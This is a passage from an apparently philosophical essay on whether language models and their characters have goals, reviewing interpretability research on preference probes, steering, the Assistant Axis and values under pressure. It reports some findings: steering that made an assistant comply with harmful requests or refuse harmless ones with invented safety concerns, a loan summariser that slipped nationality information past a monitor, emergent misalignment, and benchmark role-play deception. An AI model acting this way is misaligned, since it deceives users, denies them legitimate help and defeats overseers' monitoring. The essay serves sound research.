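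If a single agent were behind all the characters, the probes' errors might lean towards that agent's preferences whichever character was active. Gilg and colleagues tested whether the Assistant was such an agent. After they controlled for the active character's own preferences, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the character it was trained on and at 0.29 with the Assistant's. After they controlled for the preferences of both the training character and the active one, the remaining pattern most resembled the mathematician's preferences. The Assistant's came second, about level with those of Aura and a power-seeking strategist.

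No clear preference appeared in all seven characters. This is evidence against the Assistant being a hidden agent behind the others, but weaker evidence against hidden agents in general. The comparison used only these characters' preferences, so it could have missed an agent with very different ones. The tasks were also things people ask of chatbots, so they would reveal little about an agent that cared about something else.

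### Steering the choices, and where it failed

To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. Moving from strong negative to strong positive steering raised the chance that Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to 99%. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Under the six character prompts, the chance rose from about 5% to 95% on average.

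The researchers chose the range of strengths after seeing some results, so these endpoints are exploratory. But the effect doesn't seem to come from making Gemma follow its prompt more closely, because steering could make Kross choose a harmless task over a harmful one.

In open-ended conversation, the same steering strengthened Kross's character, raising his average score for evilness from 3.1 to 4.9. The Assistant's score stayed at 1.0, the bottom of the scale, but its behavior changed in other ways. With positive steering, it complied with 65% of harmful requests, up from none, and turned down some work as beneath it. With negative steering, it refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns to justify the refusals.

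These results show that a state that tracks preferences can direct the model's choices, which satisfies part of the representational criterion. But that state may not be what normally directs them. When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from Gemma's activations, only 1% or 2% of its choices changed, compared with 3% to 25% when they removed a random direction. Perhaps Gemma stores the same information along other directions, or its choices usually depend on other states.

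Steering also failed on Qwen, although the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. Gilg and colleagues tried six layers on ten pairs of tasks and never changed the probability of a choice by more than 0.06. Steering up to 40 times as strongly at the best of those layers changed it by only 0.05 to 0.17. Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts, which may make it harder to steer this way, but the pilot was too small to tell.

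The probes also failed to transfer between characters when the researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of prompting for one. The Assistant's probe predicted the sadist's utilities with a correlation of −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the Assistant's with a correlation of +0.05. Each probe worked well on the character it was trained on, with correlations of 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. So the two characters shared almost nothing that these probes could detect.

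Fine-tuning changes the network, which makes this result less relevant to ownership. The successful tests with prompted characters used Gemma, not Qwen, so the failure could be due to the model rather than to fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller post-trained model, a probe trained on the Assistant beat the baseline for all eleven characters that other researchers had trained into the model's weights.

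Gilg and colleagues didn't test a base model. Work cited by Marks and colleagues gives some reason to expect a similar preference vector in one, since it found that under 1% of the features in a post-trained model were new. But those new features often concern behaviours specific to assistants, such as refusing requests, and the preference vector affects refusals, so it could have originated partly in post-training.

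### Truth that depends on the role

A character's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its desires, and a model's representation of truth can also change with the role it plays. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed this mainly in the post-trained Gemma 3 27B.

Researchers gave the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with each possible answer. They then trained a probe to identify the correct answers from the model's activations. The probe clearly separated right answers from wrong ones until the researchers told the model in a prompt that it was "opposite day" and gave examples of reversed answers. The probe then scored wrong answers as more factual than right ones.

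The probe might have been tracking which answer the situation called for, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a new one to separate true from false both normally and on opposite day. They tested it during a conversation about the model's consciousness and during another in which the model began by discussing the power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but they reversed for questions about the subject of the conversation, including whether the model has subjective experiences.

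The researchers replayed both conversations from scripts, as if Gemma had written them. A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness gave similar results. In another script, two language models argued about whether they were conscious, and after a few turns the representation of the disputed facts began to swing back and forth. If a network wrote alternate lines for a seller and a buyer, its representation of a claim such as "the roof is sound" might swing in the same way.

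By the representational criterion, this supports attributing beliefs to the character more than to the network, since the same weights represented the same claim as true in one role and false in another. Although this isn't evidence of a goal, it shows that the output of a probe for a goal could mean something different when the character changes, so a tester would have to check the probe separately in each role.

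A science-fiction story, presented explicitly as a story, changed Gemma's representations much less than a conversation did. Gemma's post-training taught it to produce the assistant's side of conversations, and a base model has had no such training, so it is unknown whether a base model would show the same difference. The result therefore doesn't establish that the effects would be weak in the house sale, which is also a story.

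### The Assistant Axis, and steering base models

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from inside base models. The researchers began with three post-trained models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a swarm, and answered 240 questions under five different prompts for each role, giving 1,200 answers per role. The researchers discarded answers that didn't express the role and averaged the activations over the rest, so that each role became a point in activation space.

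Lu and colleagues then looked for the directions along which these points varied most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the default Assistant was close to the reviewer and consultant end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the Assistant's average activations and the average for the other roles.

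Steering the post-trained models a little away from the Assistant made them more likely to fully adopt a role. For example, a model prompted to be a lawyer became less likely to add that it was a language model. Steering further often produced a mystical or theatrical style of speech.

Lu and colleagues also gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the answers that the post-trained version had written. The main directions in the base model's activations were nearly identical to those in the post-trained model's. This shows that the base model distinguishes the same kinds of character when it reads, but it doesn't show what the base model would write.

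Steering base models towards the Assistant end of the axis made helpful human types, such as consultants and coaches, more likely and spiritual figures less likely. These models had no post-training, so the direction must have been able to influence which characters they wrote even before post-training.

If the model is viewed as a mixture of characters, steering changes the probability of each character given the text. A coach and a prophet want different things, so steering also affects which goals appear in the story. This result fits the view that a base model's goals belong to its characters. The evidence is representational, but the axis represents a type of character rather than an outcome that anyone pursues, so it does not meet the criterion for a goal.

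The house sale would allow a more specific test. If steering a base model towards the Assistant end of the axis made the seller accept lower offers, the axis might represent a low price, or the steering might have made everyone in the story more accommodating. The second explanation would be better if the same steering also made the buyer offer more.

### Editing what an instance has stored

An instance's stored activations normally depend only on the text and the weights, so it is hard to tell whether a character persists because of the text or because of what the network computed from it. Beckmann and Butlin separated these explanations in a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, a post-trained model. They gave it a conversation in which it had gradually become the character Aura. They then shifted the keys and values stored for its past replies towards the Assistant, by about 15% in layers 32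 to 47, without changing the text.

They asked the model who it was ten times with the edit and ten times without. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. They also asked 12 other questions, ten times each, and a language model rated the answers from 0 for fully Assistant to 9 for fully Aura. The edit lowered the average rating from 5.5 to 2.1.

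The text and the weights were identical in both conditions, so the difference came from the instance's stored activations. This supports the view that the instance carries a character from one turn to the next. However, the evidence concerns how a character's identity is represented, and the researchers didn't measure whether Aura pursued anything. They call the results preliminary. To test a goal in the same way, researchers could edit what an instance had stored about the seller's lowest acceptable price and see whether she then accepted an offer she should refuse according to the visible text.

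A companion experiment suggests that the character isn't active all the time. Beckmann and Butlin kept the model close to the Assistant while it wrote replies but didn't intervene while it read the user's messages. The activations during the user's messages were nearly the same as in the unedited conversation. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user during those messages. If a base model does something similar, a direction that represents the seller's firmness in her lines could represent the buyer's firmness in his.

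### Values before and after post-training

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with those of its instruction-tuned version. This was an exploratory addition to a larger study of ten post-trained models. Both versions received the same prompts, based on 36 scenarios that set one value against another. In one, an upstream country plans a water project that would bring it regional dominance but badly damage its neighbours' ecosystems. GPT-4o rated how strongly each answer expressed the two values, and the researchers combined these ratings across scenarios into a profile of ten values.

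In some prompts, the model had to answer as a character who supported a particular value, such as a strategist seeking power for the state. In others, the character opposed the value, or no character was assigned. Both the base and post-trained models expressed a value most when the character supported it and least when the character opposed it. The base model's results are behavioural evidence that the values depend on the character even without post-training. The ratings measured only what the answers expressed, not whether the model or the character worked towards an outcome.

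Some differences between values remained even when the prompt invited criticism. On a scale from −2 to +2, the base model's answers averaged +0.15 towards universalism (concern for all people and nature) and −0.67 towards power. The instruction-tuned version went further in both directions, to +0.58 and −1.35. The base model's tilt could reflect a mild preference of the network's own, or it could result from accurate prediction, since people probably write more favorably about caring for everyone than about dominating them.

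The largest differences appeared under pressure. Zhang and colleagues told the models that time had run out, compromise was forbidden and they had to defend their decision as a "necessary evil". The table shows how much the priority of five values rose or fell compared with the same conflicts without pressure.

| Value | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Power | +2.97 | +0.77 |
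| Stimulation | +0.39 | −0.49 |
| Hedonism | +0.30 | −0.96 |
| Conformity | −1.34 | +0.40 |
| Universalism | −1.87 | +0.07 |

The base model's choices in these figures may reflect the kind of document it was given. A document that forbids compromise and speaks of necessary evils sounds like a thriller or a military briefing, and decision-makers in such texts often choose power. A base model that continued the document accurately would write the same choice. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the base model wants power and that post-training mostly hides it. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they describe the comparison as preliminary because it covers one pair of models. Researchers could test the simpler explanation by keeping the deadline and the ban on compromise but presenting them in the minutes of a hospital ethics committee. If the base model's continuations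 still favoured power, and did so more than minutes written by people, the resemblance to a thriller would no longer explain its choices.

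## Why the criteria give different answers

Whether that base model wants power depends partly on what counts as wanting it, and the three criteria could give three different answers.

The table applies the three criteria to five simpler cases. The candidate goal is a set temperature for the thermostat and a high price for the lookup table and the base model. For the assistant, it is helpfulness and the other preferences that post-training encourages.

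| Case | Behavioural | Intentional-stance | Representational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes in mild weather; no in a hard frost with a window open, because it has only one response | No: "if it is too cold, start heating" predicts it just as well | No: the dial setting stands for a temperature, but nothing plans with it |
| Giant lookup table of a seller's replies | Yes: it haggles well against any buyer for an hour | Yes: no rule short enough to use predicts its replies as well | No: nothing in it compares prices |
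| Base model playing the seller | Untested, probably yes: a good predictor should write a seller who adapts to obstacles | Untested, probably yes: her interest in the price predicts her next line | Evidence missing: no study has looked for a state that stands for her price and directs her lines |
| The same base model over all prompts | Untested, almost certainly no: it writes buyers too | Untested, probably no: "it writes likely text" covers far more openings | Evidence missing: no study has looked for a state that favours high prices in every story |
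| Post-trained assistant | Partly: it chooses consistently, but rarely works harder for outcomes it prefers | Largely yes: helpfulness plus the prompt's instructions predicts much of what it does | Partly: a preference vector predicts choices in two models but steers them in only one |

All six verdicts on the base model rest on argument or indirect evidence, such as the finding that one base model's expressed values became stronger or weaker depending on the character in the prompt.

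The thermostat and the lookup table are both simple mechanisms that don't plan, yet the intentional stance gives different answers for them. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests why. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different inputs. Its desire for food unites these behaviours, whereas physiology is unlikely to reveal anything that unites them and sets them apart from the rest. A thermostat has one switch, and one mechanism explains everything it does, so attributing a desire for 65 degrees to it adds nothing to the explanation.

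The seller's refusals, bluffs and small concessions are more like the animal's behaviour. "It finds the matching string and types the next sentence" is true of them all, but it is equally true of a table that talks like Block's aunt, so it doesn't explain why this table bargains. Explaining the base model's seller by saying "It writes likely text" has the same shortcoming.

Beckmann and Butlin report Goldstein and Lederman's compact description of assistants: an instance tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also pursues goals that the prompt specifies. Beckmann and Butlin think this misses cases such as Aura, which can appear without explicit instruction, and that including personas in the description would make it predict better.

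### Four choices behind the verdicts

People who disagree about a case have often made different choices about whose goal they are asking about, which prompts count, whether internal structure is part of having a goal or only evidence of one, and what the attribution is for. In the house sale example, changing any one of these choices can reverse the answer.

Suppose a base model writes both the seller's and the buyer's parts. The seller will take no less than $225,000, the buyer will pay no more than $235,000, and both bargain well, so in the stories they settle at about $230,000. A seller who bargained at random against this buyer would get, say, $227,000. The model's seller beats that baseline by $3,000, so by the behavioural criterion it has the goal of getting a high price.

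The same stories can be used to test the instance. The instance wrote the buyer's lines too, so the right baseline is two characters who both bargain at random. They would also settle at about $230,000 on average, so the instance has not raised the price at all and fails the test.

The answer can also change if the seller stays the same but the range of prompts widens. Suppose the range now includes prompts in which the same woman sells to her daughter, and she usually asks for much less than she could get. She no longer promotes a high price throughout the range. One tester will say that the new prompts are irrelevant and she still has the goal, while another will say that she only ever wanted a high price from strangers. The result for the network also depends on which prompts count, and it fails once prompts about buyers are included.

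Internal structure affects the answer even if every line of the story stays the same. Researchers might examine the network and find no state that represents the price, only separate habits that produce the seller's tactics, one for low offers, another for bad surveys, and so on. Dennett's *True Believers* describes two views of belief that we can extend to desire. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact about which an observer can make educated guesses. On the second, interpretationism, it is more like having style or talent. The seller with separate habits can have a goal on the second view but not on the first.

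Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) side with Dennett in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, but they allow that an explicit representation might be sufficient for a belief without being necessary. Their example is a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can use this pattern to predict the program's moves, even if the program finds each attack separately through search and has no general representation of discovered attacks.

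Finally, whether an attribution is justified can depend on its purpose, even when the character and the evidence stay the same. A buyer deciding what to offer needs to know whether the seller will hold out, and "she wants a high price" is good enough for that. Someone asking the moral question of whether anybody is worse off when the house sells cheaply needs a reason to think that the seller can be worse off, which the same evidence doesn't provide.

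### Why each kind of evidence needs the other

Researchers cannot avoid these choices by looking inside the network, because identifying an internal state as a goal depends partly on the behaviour it produces. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) likewise defines the project as interpreting a system's mechanisms and behaviour together in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire.

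Gilg and colleagues, for example, found the preference vector using only the models' choices between tasks, but it also separates true statements from false ones. The average scores of the two groups differed by about 1.9 standard deviations on the post-trained Gemma and 1.3 on the post-trained Qwen. Gilg and colleagues treat this as a sign that the vector generalises to other kinds of preference. A researcher who had started with true and false statements might have called the same direction a truth vector. The best reason for calling it a preference vector is the behavioural evidence that adding it changes which task Gemma chooses.

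*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that this problem is general, because a probe often can't rule out other explanations of the state it has found. One of its examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it as a basis for action. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly constant across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe how the system behaves.

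The same paper questions Williams's conclusion that language models show only weak commitment to a plan. Claude's "rabbit" and "habit" features were active together, but people who have settled on a plan often keep a Plan B too, and having one affects how they carry out Plan A. A better test of commitment would be to make the preferred ending harder to reach and see when the model switches.

The paper also includes an example from neuroscience. Biologists had studied how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals by applying them to the whole fish. After watching the fish catch prey, they realised that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied those, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

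I think this makes a good case against relying on probes alone, but behaviour alone doesn't settle the matter either.

Smith and colleagues describe a model that other researchers trained by reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications. Another copy of the model read each summary and made the decision. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of disfavoured nationalities more critically. It might have been planning to get information about nationality past the monitor, or it might just have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a reflex, because the training environment was so narrow, but they think settling the question would take further investigation.

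If we know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. We can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and so infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, we are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires, so many combinations of the two fit what it does. And when a model only converses, it takes no other actions that could contradict what it says.

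The dependence between the two kinds of evidence needn't be circular. A researcher can use behaviour on one set of prompts to propose that a state is a goal, then edit the state and check the effect on prompts of a different kind. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* recommends severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. If the hypothesis is that the network wants high prices, stories about buyers would be a much more severe test than another thousand stories about stubborn sellers.

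### What this does to a working test

Smith and colleagues came to these problems by asking how anyone could check that a deception detector works. Such a detector would flag a model that was trying to mislead people, perhaps by reading its activations. To check it, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, so each label is partly a claim about a goal. Their own experiments used post-trained models.

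One example comes from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified material under the White House and knows about an incident nobody else has noticed. The President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a scene in which the agent snaps to attention, hides his nerves and assures the President that every document is secure.

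MASK would count this as dishonest. But the stage directions suggest that Gemini treated the description as a role-play prompt. If so, the agent it plays is deceiving the President, while the assistant is writing fiction for a user who knows that it is fiction. Whether the example should be labelled "deceptive" depends on whether the label describes the agent's goal or the assistant's.

Other evidence also suggests that models recognise these scenarios as artificial. Larger and newer models generally found most of MASK's prompts implausible as real instructions. When asked what job the writer of such a prompt most likely had, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues caution that a model may not consider whether a scenario is realistic until it is asked.

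A prompt can also change what a model seems to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, hoping to create a simple case of a model lying about its identity. Gemini claimed to be Qwen so persistently that they thought the prompt had probably changed its belief. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. In the MASK scenarios, a message saying that it could stop role-playing nearly always got Gemini to identify itself correctly. So when a model contradicts what it said in another context, it may be lying, playing a part or sincerely reporting a belief that the prompt gave it.

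This check would be much less informative with a base model. "You can stop role-playing now" would be another line in the document, and the model might continue with an actor leaving the stage. Because the model has no usual speaker to return to, that continuation would not reveal what the network believed while it was writing the scene.

### Is the disagreement only about a word?

If the criteria measure different things, perhaps people who disagree about the seller's goal are merely using "goal" in different senses. *Verbal Disputes* treats such disagreements as obstacles that we should usually get past in order to discuss the substance. One way to find out is to ban the word "goal" and see whether anything is left to disagree about. Here there is, because the claims behind the word lead to different predictions:

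- **New prompts.** Only a goal of the network's own should raise prices in stories about buyers.
- **Editing an internal state.** If one state stands for a high price and directs the seller, suppressing it should weaken her refusals, her bluffs and her slow concessions together. If she runs on separate habits, removing one should leave the others intact. Someone who claims only that the goal predicts her behaviour can accept either result.
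- **Unforeseen situations.** A system that works out which replies lead to a better price should cope with some situations that nobody planned for. The lookup table stops when its hour of listed conversations runs out.
- **Further training.** Suppose developers train the model to write generous car sellers. If car sellers and house sellers depend on a shared state, the house sellers should become more generous too. If they depend on separate habits, they may hardly change.

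Even after all these tests, two people who agreed about everything the lookup table would do, and how, could still argue about whether it wanted a high price. Their dispute would be verbal, but it could still matter, because *Verbal Disputes* recognises that what we ought to count as falling under a term can be a serious practical question. If a law protected systems with goals, for example, somebody would have to decide whether the table counted as one.

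### Which criterion suits which purpose

To forecast what a model will do in one deployment, it is usually best to start with the intentional stance and attribute the goal to the character. People already use the stance this way. Smith and colleagues imagine a programmer who notices that Gemini is confused because it thinks the project uses one software tool when it uses another, and who decides to correct this in the prompt without needing a theory of belief.

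Behavioural tests can then show how far the forecast holds, provided they cover the conditions that will vary in use. If a company wants a base model to play sellers against human buyers, it should test the model with many kinds of buyer and check how often it writes a seller who concedes easily. It doesn't need to test unrelated uses, such as the prices the model writes in a children's story.

Predicting how further training will change a model requires evidence from inside the network. Beckmann and Butlin discuss emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour much more broadly. In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, a post-trained model, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, while control models fine-tuned on secure code did not. The description "it wants to be helpful" may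 have predicted the original model's behaviour well, but it did not predict this change.

Later studies found directions in models' activations for traits such as evil and sycophancy, and these directions predicted how narrow training would shift a model's character. This may be because training can reduce error more easily by moving the model along an existing direction than by teaching it a narrow habit. Like the Assistant Axis, such a direction represents a kind of character and not a goal, but it carries information about how the network will generalise that a list of past outputs may lack. These forecasts concern post-trained models, so researchers would need to test separately whether they work when training starts from a base model.

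Judging moral status requires more than either kind of forecast. Beckmann and Butlin report the view that an entity must have at least minimally coherent desires or values to have coherent interests. Without such interests, it seems that nothing could benefit or harm it. A base model judged over all its prompts does badly by this standard. The seller does better, but her desires may last only a few pages, and a fictionalist would deny that they are real. A behavioural test can't settle the matter, since the lookup table passes it too.

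Finding a representation that directs behaviour may not settle whether a system has goals either. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini credit the agents in Smallville with desires in Fodor's sense. They expect functionalists who define desire by its role in common-sense psychology to agree. But psychofunctionalists, who take the relevant roles from the scientific study of minds, may disagree because these agents work so differently from humans internally. Consciousness would also matter greatly in judging moral status, and none of the three criteria tests for it.
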